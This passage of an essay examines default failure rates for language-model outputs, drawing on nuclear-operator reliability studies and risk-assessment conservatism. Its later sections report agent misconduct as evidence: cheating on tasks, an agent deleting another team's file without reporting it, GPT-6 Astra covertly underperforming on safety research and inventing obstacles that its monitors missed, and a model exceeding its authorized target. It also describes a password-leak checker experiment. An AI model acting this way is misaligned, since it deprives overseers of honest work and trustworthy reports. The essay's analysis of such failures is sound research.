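| Close the backup valve on a leaking relief valve, with a correct indicator | not included | 0 of 7 |
| Close the same valve, with a wrong indicator | not included | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
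| After missing that deadline, start it within 25 minutes | no data | 0 of 7 |

The NRC's summary reports no failures on the first task in the easier version, but the table in the 2016 paper lists one. The last task has no data for the easier version because every crew met the earlier deadline. Simulator problems left ten usable crews in the water-loss emergencies.

Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' estimates typically differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the tube leaks and about 10 for the loss of water. The closer agreement may not mean much, because the analysts had by then seen the results for the tube leaks.

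Some of the disagreement came from how analysts applied the same method. In the harder version, half of the crews failed to isolate the leaking steam generator within 25 minutes. Teams from the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory both used SPAR-H to predict this failure rate. According to Massaiu, the Idaho team judged the time insufficient, which sets the error rate to 1, while the NRC team considered the time limited but rated it as normal, which leaves the default unchanged.

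As a group, the predictions mostly ranked the tasks correctly, with higher error rates for the hardest ones. But many of the predictions for the hardest tasks were too low, including for the valve task with the wrong indicator, which all seven crews failed. The NRC also found that no method gave consistently high or low estimates, so an analyst can't make an estimate conservative just by choosing a certain method.

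Many teams made the opposite mistake on the last task. They assumed a crew that had missed the first deadline was more likely to miss the second, but all seven crews succeeded soon afterward. This assumption raised the Idaho team's estimate for the easier version from 5.8% to 19.2%.

The study was much better at exposing estimates that were too low for hard tasks than at checking small error rates. For tasks with no failures in 14 attempts, the NRC's 90% interval for the true rate runs from 0.01% to 13%, which includes both of SPAR-H's defaults. The hard scenarios were rare combinations of problems, and some deadlines were stricter than those in ordinary risk studies, so the failure counts don't show how often crews fail in real plants.

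### What carries over to language models

The valve task shows most clearly why a default needs to specify its conditions. In the harder version of the tube leak, every crew had to close the same backup valve. For half the crews, an indicator correctly showed that the relief valve was open, and for the other half it wrongly showed that the valve was closed. An average failure rate of 50% would describe neither situation. Massaiu quotes the psychologist Neville Moray, who rejected the search for "a context-free universal fact about human performance". A language model may likewise do well when it is given a shop's refund policy and badly when the policy is missing or out of date.

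THERP's tables are more useful than a single rate for all outputs because they list specific tasks. An analyst can check whether reading a digital indicator in one control room differs in important ways from reading one in another. The default of 0.1 for language-model outputs covers refund answers, legal research and summaries of scientific papers, so a planner can't tell which of these it was based on. A similar table for language models might have separate entries for quoting a number from a supplied document and for answering from memory.

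A table of default error rates for language models would go out of date much faster than one for human operators. The 2005 version of SPAR-H still used a default from a 1975 study, which was defensible because reactor operators and their basic tasks changed slowly. Even so, Massaiu warns that data on operator errors can become unusable when a plant changes its procedures. The two OpenAI models that differed more than fourfold in errors per response were released only a few months apart, so every entry would need to include the model version as well as the task.

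A language model's wrong answer resembles the wrong outputs of nuclear plant software, whose probability Bäckström and colleagues couldn't estimate from operating experience. The system keeps running, and perhaps nobody notices the error. A support bot that has run for a year without crashing may still have given thousands of customers the wrong refund period.

Bäckström and colleagues also assume that identical copies of a program fail together, because they receive the same inputs. A planner who takes a majority vote over five answers from the same language model should be equally cautious about assuming that the errors are independent, an assumption Patel and colleagues made in their voting calculation.

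Findings about whether one failure makes the next more likely are harder to apply to language models. The Halden crews recovered after missing a deadline, partly because new information and their procedures gave them another chance to notice the problem. By contrast, the coding agent cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* did much worse after a failed edit. A planner would need data from the specific system to know which pattern to expect.

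## What makes a failure probability conservative

People who call a failure probability conservative may mean any of four things:

- They chose a single value that they believe is too high.
- They calculated an upper confidence bound from test results.
- They worked out the worst value consistent with the few beliefs they are willing to state.
- They made a decision that limits the loss if their estimate is wrong.

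Gooen's default of 0.1 for language-model outputs counts as a deliberately high value because Gooen didn't calculate it from tests or derive it from stated beliefs.

### A deliberately high value

In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, environmental health researcher Adam Finkel (1994) calls an estimate conservative if the analyst believes it is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. By this definition, a planner who thinks a bot probably gets fewer than 10% of replies wrong can call a default of 0.1 conservative. But 0.1 overstates the risk only if the true rate is lower, and the planner needed a default because nobody knows the true rate.

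Finkel also distinguishes the level of conservatism, which is how unlikely the estimate is to be too low, from the amount, which is how far it lies above a central estimate. A physicist's cautious figure for the speed of light might have a 99% chance of being high enough but exceed the best estimate by only one mile per second. The table applies both measures to a failure probability of 0.1, using the Delegation Risk Framework's two priors for language models.

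| Prior | Median failure rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1 | Value with a 5% chance of being too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 7.4% | 39% | 28% |
| Beta(8, 80) | 8.8% | 35% | 15% |

The value 0.1 is only slightly conservative under both priors. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, points out that any such choice implies a judgment about how bad an underestimate is compared with an overestimate. An analyst who picks the value with a 5% chance of being too low treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate (95 divided by 5). By the same arithmetic, a planner who holds either of Gooen's priors and picks 0.1 treats an underestimate as less than twice as bad.

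### Confidence bounds and worst cases

An upper confidence bound is calculated from test results by a method that gives a value below the true failure rate in only a stated share of cases, such as 5%. If staff check 50 replies and find 2 wrong, the observed rate is 4% and the 95% upper bound is about 12%. A planner without test results can't calculate a bound, so a default can't be conservative in this sense, however high it is.

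A planner without data can still work out a worst case from beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The original requirement for the reactor's main protection software was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a simpler hardware backup, and a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in 1 in 10,000, it was cautious enough to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate.

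To test that kind of reasoning, suppose a planner will state only one belief, which is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01. The chance of a failure on the next use is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how probable the planner finds each one. The average is highest if every rate is as high as the belief allows. That puts 95% of the probability at 0.01 and the other 5% at 1, a system that always fails. The average is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595. In general, if the planner has confidence 1 − x that the rate is below y:

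chance of failure on the next use ≤ x + y − xy

Being 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.01 supports a conservative failure probability of only about 0.06. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence would still leave about 0.05, because the 5% doubt alone contributes that much. In the Sizewell argument, the experts would have needed 99.91% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 to treat 1 in 1,000 as conservative.

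By the same formula, 0.1 is a worst case if a planner is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5.3%, or 99% confident that it is below 9.1%. A planner who is only 90% confident would have to claim a rate of zero to get down to 0.1.

This worst case is pessimistic, since few planners believe that a bot has a 5% chance of getting every reply wrong. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful on its own, but even a few dozen uses without a failure lower it sharply.

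They also warn that a prior conservative for one quantity is generally not conservative for another. Suppose the shop has its bot answer each question twice, and a customer gets a wrong answer only if both attempts are wrong. Squaring 0.0595 gives 0.35%. But the belief behind the 0.0595 allows a 5% chance that the bot always fails, and then a second attempt doesn't help. The worst-case probability of two wrong answers is therefore about 5%, or 14 times the squared figure.

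### Caution in the decision

A planner can also be cautious without raising the estimate. Finkel describes a traveler who doesn't know whether the airport will have no line or a 20-minute one. The traveler allows for the line because missing a plane is much worse than waiting for it. Finkel uses the example to defend conservative estimates, but the traveler can leave early while still thinking the line is unlikely.

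People can be cautious about a risk without overestimating its probability. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, give the example of insurance. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They would do so because losing a house would be terrible, without having to persuade themselves that a fire is likely. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise argues that a risk estimate should not depend on the decision maker's preferences, which should enter when the decision is made.

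The shop could require a person to approve any refund over $100. That rule limits the damage from a wrong promise whether the bot fails 1% of the time or 30%, so it still works if the planner's estimate of the failure rate is badly wrong. I expect few other precautions to be as dependable for a planner with no data.

### The argument for leaning high

Gooen advises erring toward overestimates. The argument for doing so has three premises: an underestimate does more harm than an overestimate, the only harm from an overestimate is some lost usefulness, and later data will correct the error.

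Underestimating a failure probability is clearly worse than overestimating it when the harm is severe and permanent. Finkel argues that the public, through its laws and through professions such as medicine and structural engineering, has consistently preferred wasted money to avoidable deaths. For a support bot, overestimating can be the more expensive mistake. Suppose the bot would save the shop $1,500 a month in staff time, and each wrong reply costs $20, as before. If the true failure rate is 0.01 and the shop assumes 0.1, it expects to lose $2,000 a month on errors, so it rejects the bot and gives up a net gain of $1,300 a month. If the true rate is 0.1 and the shop assumes 0.01, it launches the bot and loses $500 a month.

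An overestimate can also reduce safety by leading a planner to choose a less reliable alternative to the model. Suppose the shop's staff get a measured 4% of replies wrong and the model would get 2% wrong. If the planner assumes 10% for the model, the planner keeps the staff, and customers receive 40 wrong replies in every 1,000 instead of 20.

Nichols and Zeckhauser give a similar example with two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000, so its expected risk is 1 in 20,000. Someone who compares the worst cases will choose A and double the expected risk. They add that regulators tend to assess new products under cautious assumptions and often don't assess the risks of the products being replaced. The same problem arises when a planner assigns a default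 failure probability to a language model that would take over people's work, but never measures how often those people make mistakes.

A shop that underestimates the failure rate and launches the bot will see wrong replies and can revise its estimate, but a shop that overestimates the rate and rejects the bot gets no replies to count, so the overestimate goes uncorrected. Finkel concedes a related problem in regulation. If an agency always uses the animal study with the highest estimate of risk, a company has almost no reason to pay for another study.

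Corrections can also come after an estimate has already influenced decisions. In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency gave high priority to regulating benzene from one type of chemical plant, using emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones.

The case for assuming a high failure probability is strongest when a failure would do permanent harm, the alternative is known to be safer, and the planner will run a trial anyway. If staff read every reply before it goes out during the trial, the planner can correct an estimate that was too high or too low.

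### Uneven and compounded caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser object that analysts exaggerate some risks more than others, which can reverse their ranking. If A is twice as risky as B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as risky as A.

Assigning the same default to every failure has this effect because it exaggerates the rarest failures most. The ranking then depends on damage alone. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* lists three ways an employee who can write checks might cause a loss. The last column shows the result if a language model takes over the job and the planner gives each failure a probability of 0.1.

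| Failure | Damage | Probability for the employee | Expected loss for the employee | Expected loss at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | $1,000 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| Unauthorized payment | $50,000 | 0.001 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Fraud | $500,000 | 0.0001 | $50 | $50,000 |

Under the default probability, fraud accounts for 91% of the expected loss, although fraud and unauthorized payments deserve equal attention when each has its own probability. The planner's only evidence for the 91% is the size of the damage.

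Caution also compounds when an analyst multiplies several cautious inputs. For example, doubling each of five factors multiplies the result by 32. In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) also calls this effect "creeping safety" and studies it for lognormal inputs, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a planner multiplies five independent, equally uncertain lognormal inputs and sets each at its 95th percentile. On a logarithmic scale, each input is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the total is 5 × 1.645 of those standard deviations above its median. But the total's standard deviation is only √5 times that of one input, because high and low values partly cancel. The total is therefore 1.645 × √5 = 3.68 of its own standard deviations above its median, which is close to the 99.99th percentile, so a planner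 who wanted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk gets about 1 in 8,500 instead.

Finkel replied that critics had exaggerated this effect. Some had raised 0.05 to the fifth power and claimed that such an estimate had a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. That calculation gives only the probability that all five inputs are too low, but one very low input can be enough to make the estimate too low.

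Finkel's other reply is about the size of the errors. When a distribution has a long upper tail, a few extreme values can raise the mean far above the typical value. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel cites a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes with an average radon level of about 10 picocuries per liter, which only about 20% of the homes exceeded. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the mean can exceed the 95th percentile, so an estimate that looks extreme may be too low for someone who cares about average losses. This applies more to damage than to failure rates, because a failure rate can't exceed 1.

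Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the mean risk estimate, which already accounts for long tails. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 2 in 100,000. That is almost twice the most likely value and about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what analysts leave out. Finkel argues that cautious inputs may make up for missing ones, such as the chemicals people inhale from contaminated water while showering. The National Research Council's *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, written in response to Finkel, favors the best available science over more conservative value judgments. For a support bot, adding a separate line for failures nobody has thought of seems better. A planner who inflates the refund-error rate to cover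 a possible privacy leak has no reason to expect the two amounts to match and will probably put the extra checks in the wrong place.

Planners should also keep the meaning of an estimate the same when they update it. In 1987 the EPA lowered its estimate of how strongly the solvent methylene chloride causes cancer by a factor of about 9. It used a new model with best estimates for 46 biological quantities, many of them uncertain. According to Finkel, a later analysis that included this uncertainty suggested that an agency wanting to stay at the 95th percentile might instead have raised the estimate by half. Some of the EPA's reduction came from replacing a cautious estimate with a central one.

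### Chains of steps

A default failure probability that is cautious for one reply can make a long task seem much less likely to succeed than it is. With a default of 0.1 per step, the estimated chance that all 20 steps of a task succeed is 12% (0.9²⁰), assuming the steps are independent. If the true failure rate is 0.02, the chance is 67%.

*Core Concepts* recommends multiplication for most chains and calls it conservative. In its example, A trusts B at 0.8 and B trusts C at 0.7, so A should trust C at 0.56. If these numbers are success rates, the chain's actual success rate depends on how often B and C fail on the same tasks. It is 70% if B fails only on tasks where C also fails, but 50% if they never fail on the same task, so 56% is not the worst case.

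When a chain of 20 steps needs every step to succeed and each step fails on 10% of tasks, the chain's success rate depends on how the failures overlap. It is 90% if every step fails on the same tasks, about 12% if the failures are independent, and 0% if every task has at least one failure. Steps carried out by one model probably fail on many of the same tasks, which would make the 12% too pessimistic.

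### A second model as a checker

Shared hard cases have the opposite effect when one model checks another. To estimate how many wrong replies will get past the checker, the planner needs the share of the bot's errors that the checker misses. If the shop's bot and the checker each have a failure rate of 0.1, multiplying the rates gives 1%, which is too low if both tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose the bot writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong. The checker misjudges 100 replies, so its error rate is also 0.1. If it approves 60 wrong replies and rejects 40 correct ones, 60 wrong replies reach customers. The failure rate is then 0.06, six times the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the two error rates.

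There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
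|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Replacing the checker with a better model from another company may therefore give less independence than a planner expects.

The 60% on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves the first model's answer if the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. If the first model fails 10% of the time, 3% of all answers would be wrong and approved. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3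 would approve far more of each other's errors. They were wrong together on about 22% of all the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly every one of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. They recommend checking each pair of model and judge against known correct answers before relying on the judge's error rates.

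Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured how often a checker approves wrong answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini a math problem and then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 attempts. Other copies of the same model then checked each answer 50 times and approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 32% of the answers that pass a single check would still be wrong.

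Adding more checkers helps less than their average miss rate suggests. In a second task, Watts and Sokol tried to make an older model, GPT-3.5, reveal a password, and accepted a reply only if at least four of six checkers approved it. They assumed that every leak was equally likely to pass a check and predicted that 2.2% of accepted replies would contain a leak, but 3.2% did. Some leaks were much harder to spot than others, and these were the most likely to be accepted. Both models are far behind current ones, so the percentages aren't a good guide for planning today, but any group of checkers that tend to miss the same failures will have the same problem.

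Safety engineers faced this problem with ordinary software. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, explain that even separately built programs may tend to fail on the same demands, so an analyst can't estimate the probability that both fail by multiplying their failure rates. The analyst can instead multiply one program's failure rate by the probability that the other is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail. The result is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect second program fails whenever the first does. The method requires the first program's failures to be independent of whether the second is perfect, once both probabilities are known.

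A few lines of code might be free of flaws, which nobody could plausibly claim of a second language model. Suppose the shop's bot states the wrong refund period in 10% of replies, and a short program blocks any reply in which the number of days differs from the policy. If the shop thinks there is a 5% chance that the program has a flaw, the probability that a reply contains a wrong period and reaches a customer is at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. This limit covers only errors in the number of days. The program will always let through a reply that gives the right period but promises a refund on an item the policy excludes.

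## Why one rate does not fit all outputs of a language model

A planner who assigns a failure rate of 0.1 to all language-model outputs assumes that they fail at similar rates. If they don't, 0.1 will be much too high for some outputs and much too low for others. A higher, more cautious rate would reduce the underestimates but make the overestimates worse.

### The reference class problem

Every output belongs to many classes. Suppose a customer who has lost the receipt asks a shop's chatbot about returning shoes. The reply is an output of a language model, an output of a particular version of that model, an answer about refunds, and an answer to someone without a receipt. Each class has its own failure rate, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which one to use the reference class problem.

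The usual advice is to pick the narrowest class that still has enough data. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer records. The shop might have only four earlier replies to customers without receipts. Language models have produced billions of outputs, but the shop would learn almost nothing from a failure rate for all of them. Statisticians can ease this trade-off by pooling data from related tasks, but a planner who needs a default has no such data.

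Even good data can leave it unclear which failure rate to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run. If a launch would take a person three hours, a researcher could therefore expect a failure rate of 54% or 65%, but neither figure is specific to three-hour launches.

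### Tasks

OpenAI's figures varied widely by type of task. The table adds three broader categories of work from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Completed without help | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 21% |
| Communication | 69% | 31% |
| Analysis | 58% | 42% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 57% |
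| Launching training runs | 35% | 65% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | 75% |

An overall failure rate for these agents depends on what people ask them to do. If 90% of tasks were monitoring and 10% were serving code, agents would fail at about 26% of all tasks. If the proportions were reversed, they would fail at about 70%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, similarly wrote that it is important to define the distribution of tasks that a measurement is about. It made this point after updating its own tests, which mostly cover software engineering and research.

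A model's high score on one set of tasks can also be a poor guide to its performance on another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

An accurate average failure rate can still give the wrong expected loss. Suppose the shop's bot answers 900 routine questions a month and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $5 each. It also answers 100 questions about exceptions to the refund policy and gets 30% of those wrong, at $100 each. The bot's overall failure rate is 3.9%, and the average cost of a mistake, weighted by how often each kind of question comes up, is $14.50. Multiplying these two figures by 1,000 replies gives an expected loss of about $570. The true expected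 loss is $3,045, more than five times as much, because the bot is more likely to fail on the questions where mistakes are more expensive.

In general, where p is the failure rate for a kind of question and d is the damage from a failure:

expected loss per reply = average p × average d + covariance of p and d

The covariance is positive when mistakes on harder questions cost more. A planner can avoid the error by using the average damage per wrong reply, about $78 here, but calculating that average requires knowing which questions the bot gets wrong.

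### Models

The security company Gray Swan publishes test results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

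The lowest cheating rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A default of 0.1 (10%) would be about 12 times the first model's rate and about a sixth of the second's. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large for imprecision to explain.

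Multiplying the default by a factor for each model does not correct it, because models that do well on one test can do badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs, much worse than OpenAI's best models. But they were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists an attack success rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

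The same model can also get different results on tests that seem to measure the same failure. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, where four OpenAI models cheated less often. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that it had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate on that test, and the next lowest was 39%.

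### Context

A model's failure rate can change even when the technical content of the task stays the same. In November 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment on GPT-6 Astra that used pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*). The researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable.

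Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. Excluding open refusals narrowed the gap from 6 percentage points to 5. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt.

Few planners would have thought to list variable names as a risk factor. Testing an earlier model wouldn't have helped either. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a planner who measured the effect on Sol would have set a multiplier of 1 for this kind of context, which would have been wrong for Astra.

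Instructions also affect the failure rate, and not always in the expected direction. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who found that telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. That result may not carry over to customer support, but a shop that adds "be careful" to its bot's instructions should check the effect before assuming a lower failure rate. The check is harder if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

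### Model versions

Defaults for language models also go out of date quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, answered 74.2% correctly. The lowest error rate fell from 92% to about 26% in less than two years.

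Progress on paid work has been slower. IT Brew reports that the best agents could complete 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs to an acceptable standard a year ago and can now complete about a fifth, so the failure rate fell from 97.5% to about 80%. A planner who had lowered an old default failure rate in line with the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam would have expected the agents to fail at fewer than 30% of the jobs.

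OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show a faster change, with the failure rate on tasks of two to four hours falling from 77% in March 2026 to 54% in October. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The tasks and the models changed together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

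A new version can remove one kind of failure and add another. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorized to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. A planner who lowers every failure rate when a better model comes out will underestimate failures like this.

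### Longer tasks

Agents fail more often at longer tasks, but the relationship is not perfectly regular. METR measures it with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's May 2026 figures for the best public models as a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours.

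The simplest way to turn such figures into a default is to assume that an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour of human working time. The chance that it completes a task of t hours is then:

P(success) = e^(−λt)

Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8).

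METR's 50% horizon of 12 hours is 8 times its 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, whereas a constant λ would give a ratio of 3.1. Both horizons are uncertain enough that 3.1 is possible for these models, but Metavert finds ratios of roughly 4 to 10 across the models it lists. A planner who calculated λ from the 12-hour horizon would expect agents to fail at about 8% of 1.5-hour tasks, but they fail at 20%. Using the 1.5-hour horizon instead would lead the planner to expect a 17% success rate on 12-hour tasks, when the actual rate is 50%.

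OpenAI's data depart from a constant rate in the same direction. Agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of tasks twice as long, whereas a constant rate implies about 21% for the longer tasks.

One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose agents always complete 32% of tasks, however long, and fail at a constant rate on the rest. If they complete 46% of all tasks at one length, they will complete 35% at twice that length, which matches OpenAI's figures. Other mixes of easy and hard tasks would fit too. Researchers may also delegate long tasks only when they expect an agent to manage them. Either way, the hourly rate a planner calculates depends on which tasks are in the sample.

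Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and also found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. With a constant hourly rate, a 30-minute task would fail about 15 times as often as a 2-minute one when both failure rates are low.

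METR's latest results add tasks for which length may be even less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the update.

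Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle in real research, because benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can grade. Its comparison with OpenAI's internal data supports this, although those data reflect the tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to delegate. A planner who uses a time horizon as a default should at least check whether a computer could grade the planned work.

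### What counts as a failure

A system's failure rate depends on how failure is defined, even when the task, model, context, date and length are fixed. Gray Swan's results for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen include rates of 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (ways of manipulating users).

The definitions can also be nested, so one set of replies yields several rates. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 replies and find factual errors in 100. Most of the errors are harmless, such as the wrong opening year for the first store. Twenty customers act on an error, for instance by mailing back an item the shop doesn't accept. In five of those cases, the shop gives a refund it didn't owe, at an average cost of $60.

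| Definition of failure | Failures in 1,000 replies | Failure rate | Average damage per failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual slip | 100 | 10% | $3 | $300 |
| An error the customer acts on | 20 | 2% | $15 | $300 |
| An error that costs the shop money | 5 | 0.5% | $60 | $300 |

All three rates are correct, and each gives the right loss when used with the damage figure in its own row. A planner who pairs the 10% rate with the $60 figure from another row gets a loss of $6,000, which is 20 times too high. Pairing the 0.5% rate with the $3 figure gives $15, which is 20 times too low.

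Gooen's default of 0.1 most likely refers to any factual error, because benchmarks count every wrong answer. But the $500 in damage that Gooen assigns to a support bot's wrong answer is more plausible for an error that costs someone money. A shop that combined the two would probably overestimate its losses by a wide margin, and might consider the result conservative.

The failure rate also depends on how the shop counts questions the bot declines to answer. Suppose the bot would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. The shop then lets it pass difficult questions to staff, and it passes on 150, of which it would have got 80 wrong and 70 right. The bot now gives 20 wrong answers, which is 2% of all questions and 2.4% of the questions it answers. But it fails to give a correct answer to 17% of all questions, up from 10%.

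The bot would score lower after this change on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but whether the change is worth making depends on what wrong answers and staff time cost the shop. If a wrong answer costs $20 and passing a question to staff costs $4, the bot should pass staff any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. Here the change saves $1,600 in wrong answers and costs $600 in staff time. The shop would lose money on the change if passing a question to staff cost more than about $10.70.

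Some failures look like successes until someone checks. METR reviewed passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours, and Metavert reports that at least 16% of those passes were illegitimate. At that rate, an agent that passes half of such tasks has properly completed at most 42% of them. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating, which it defines as going outside the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

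### When a rough starting point is good enough

Gooen's defense of 0.1 relies partly on later data to correct that figure. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and people notice them quickly, for instance because staff check every reply during a trial.

The defense is weaker when the planner updates a single rate for different kinds of output. In the earlier example, the bot got 1% of routine questions and 30% of exceptions wrong. After a month with 39 wrong replies in 1,000, a prior of Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(40, 970), with a mean of 4% and a 90% interval from about 3% to 5%. But if half of the questions after Christmas are about exceptions, the bot will get 15.5% of its replies wrong, well above that interval. More data from the old mix of questions would have made the interval narrower but no more accurate for January.

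Slow feedback causes a different problem. Suppose a landlord uses a language model to draft leases, and a mistake is discovered only when a tenant moves out three years later. By the time the landlord has a useful record of mistakes, the model that made them will be long out of date.

People may also be slow to notice problems. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag Astra's poor work on safety research as misbehavior. Researchers became suspicious when Astra invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions, and one project made no progress for days until its researcher switched to another model. If the work had been slightly worse but still progressing, the researchers might have blamed the difficulty of the problem.

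When the stakes are high, a failure rate can't be learned by waiting for failures. A hospital, for example, can't guess how often a model recommends a dangerous dose and then revise the guess after patients are injured.

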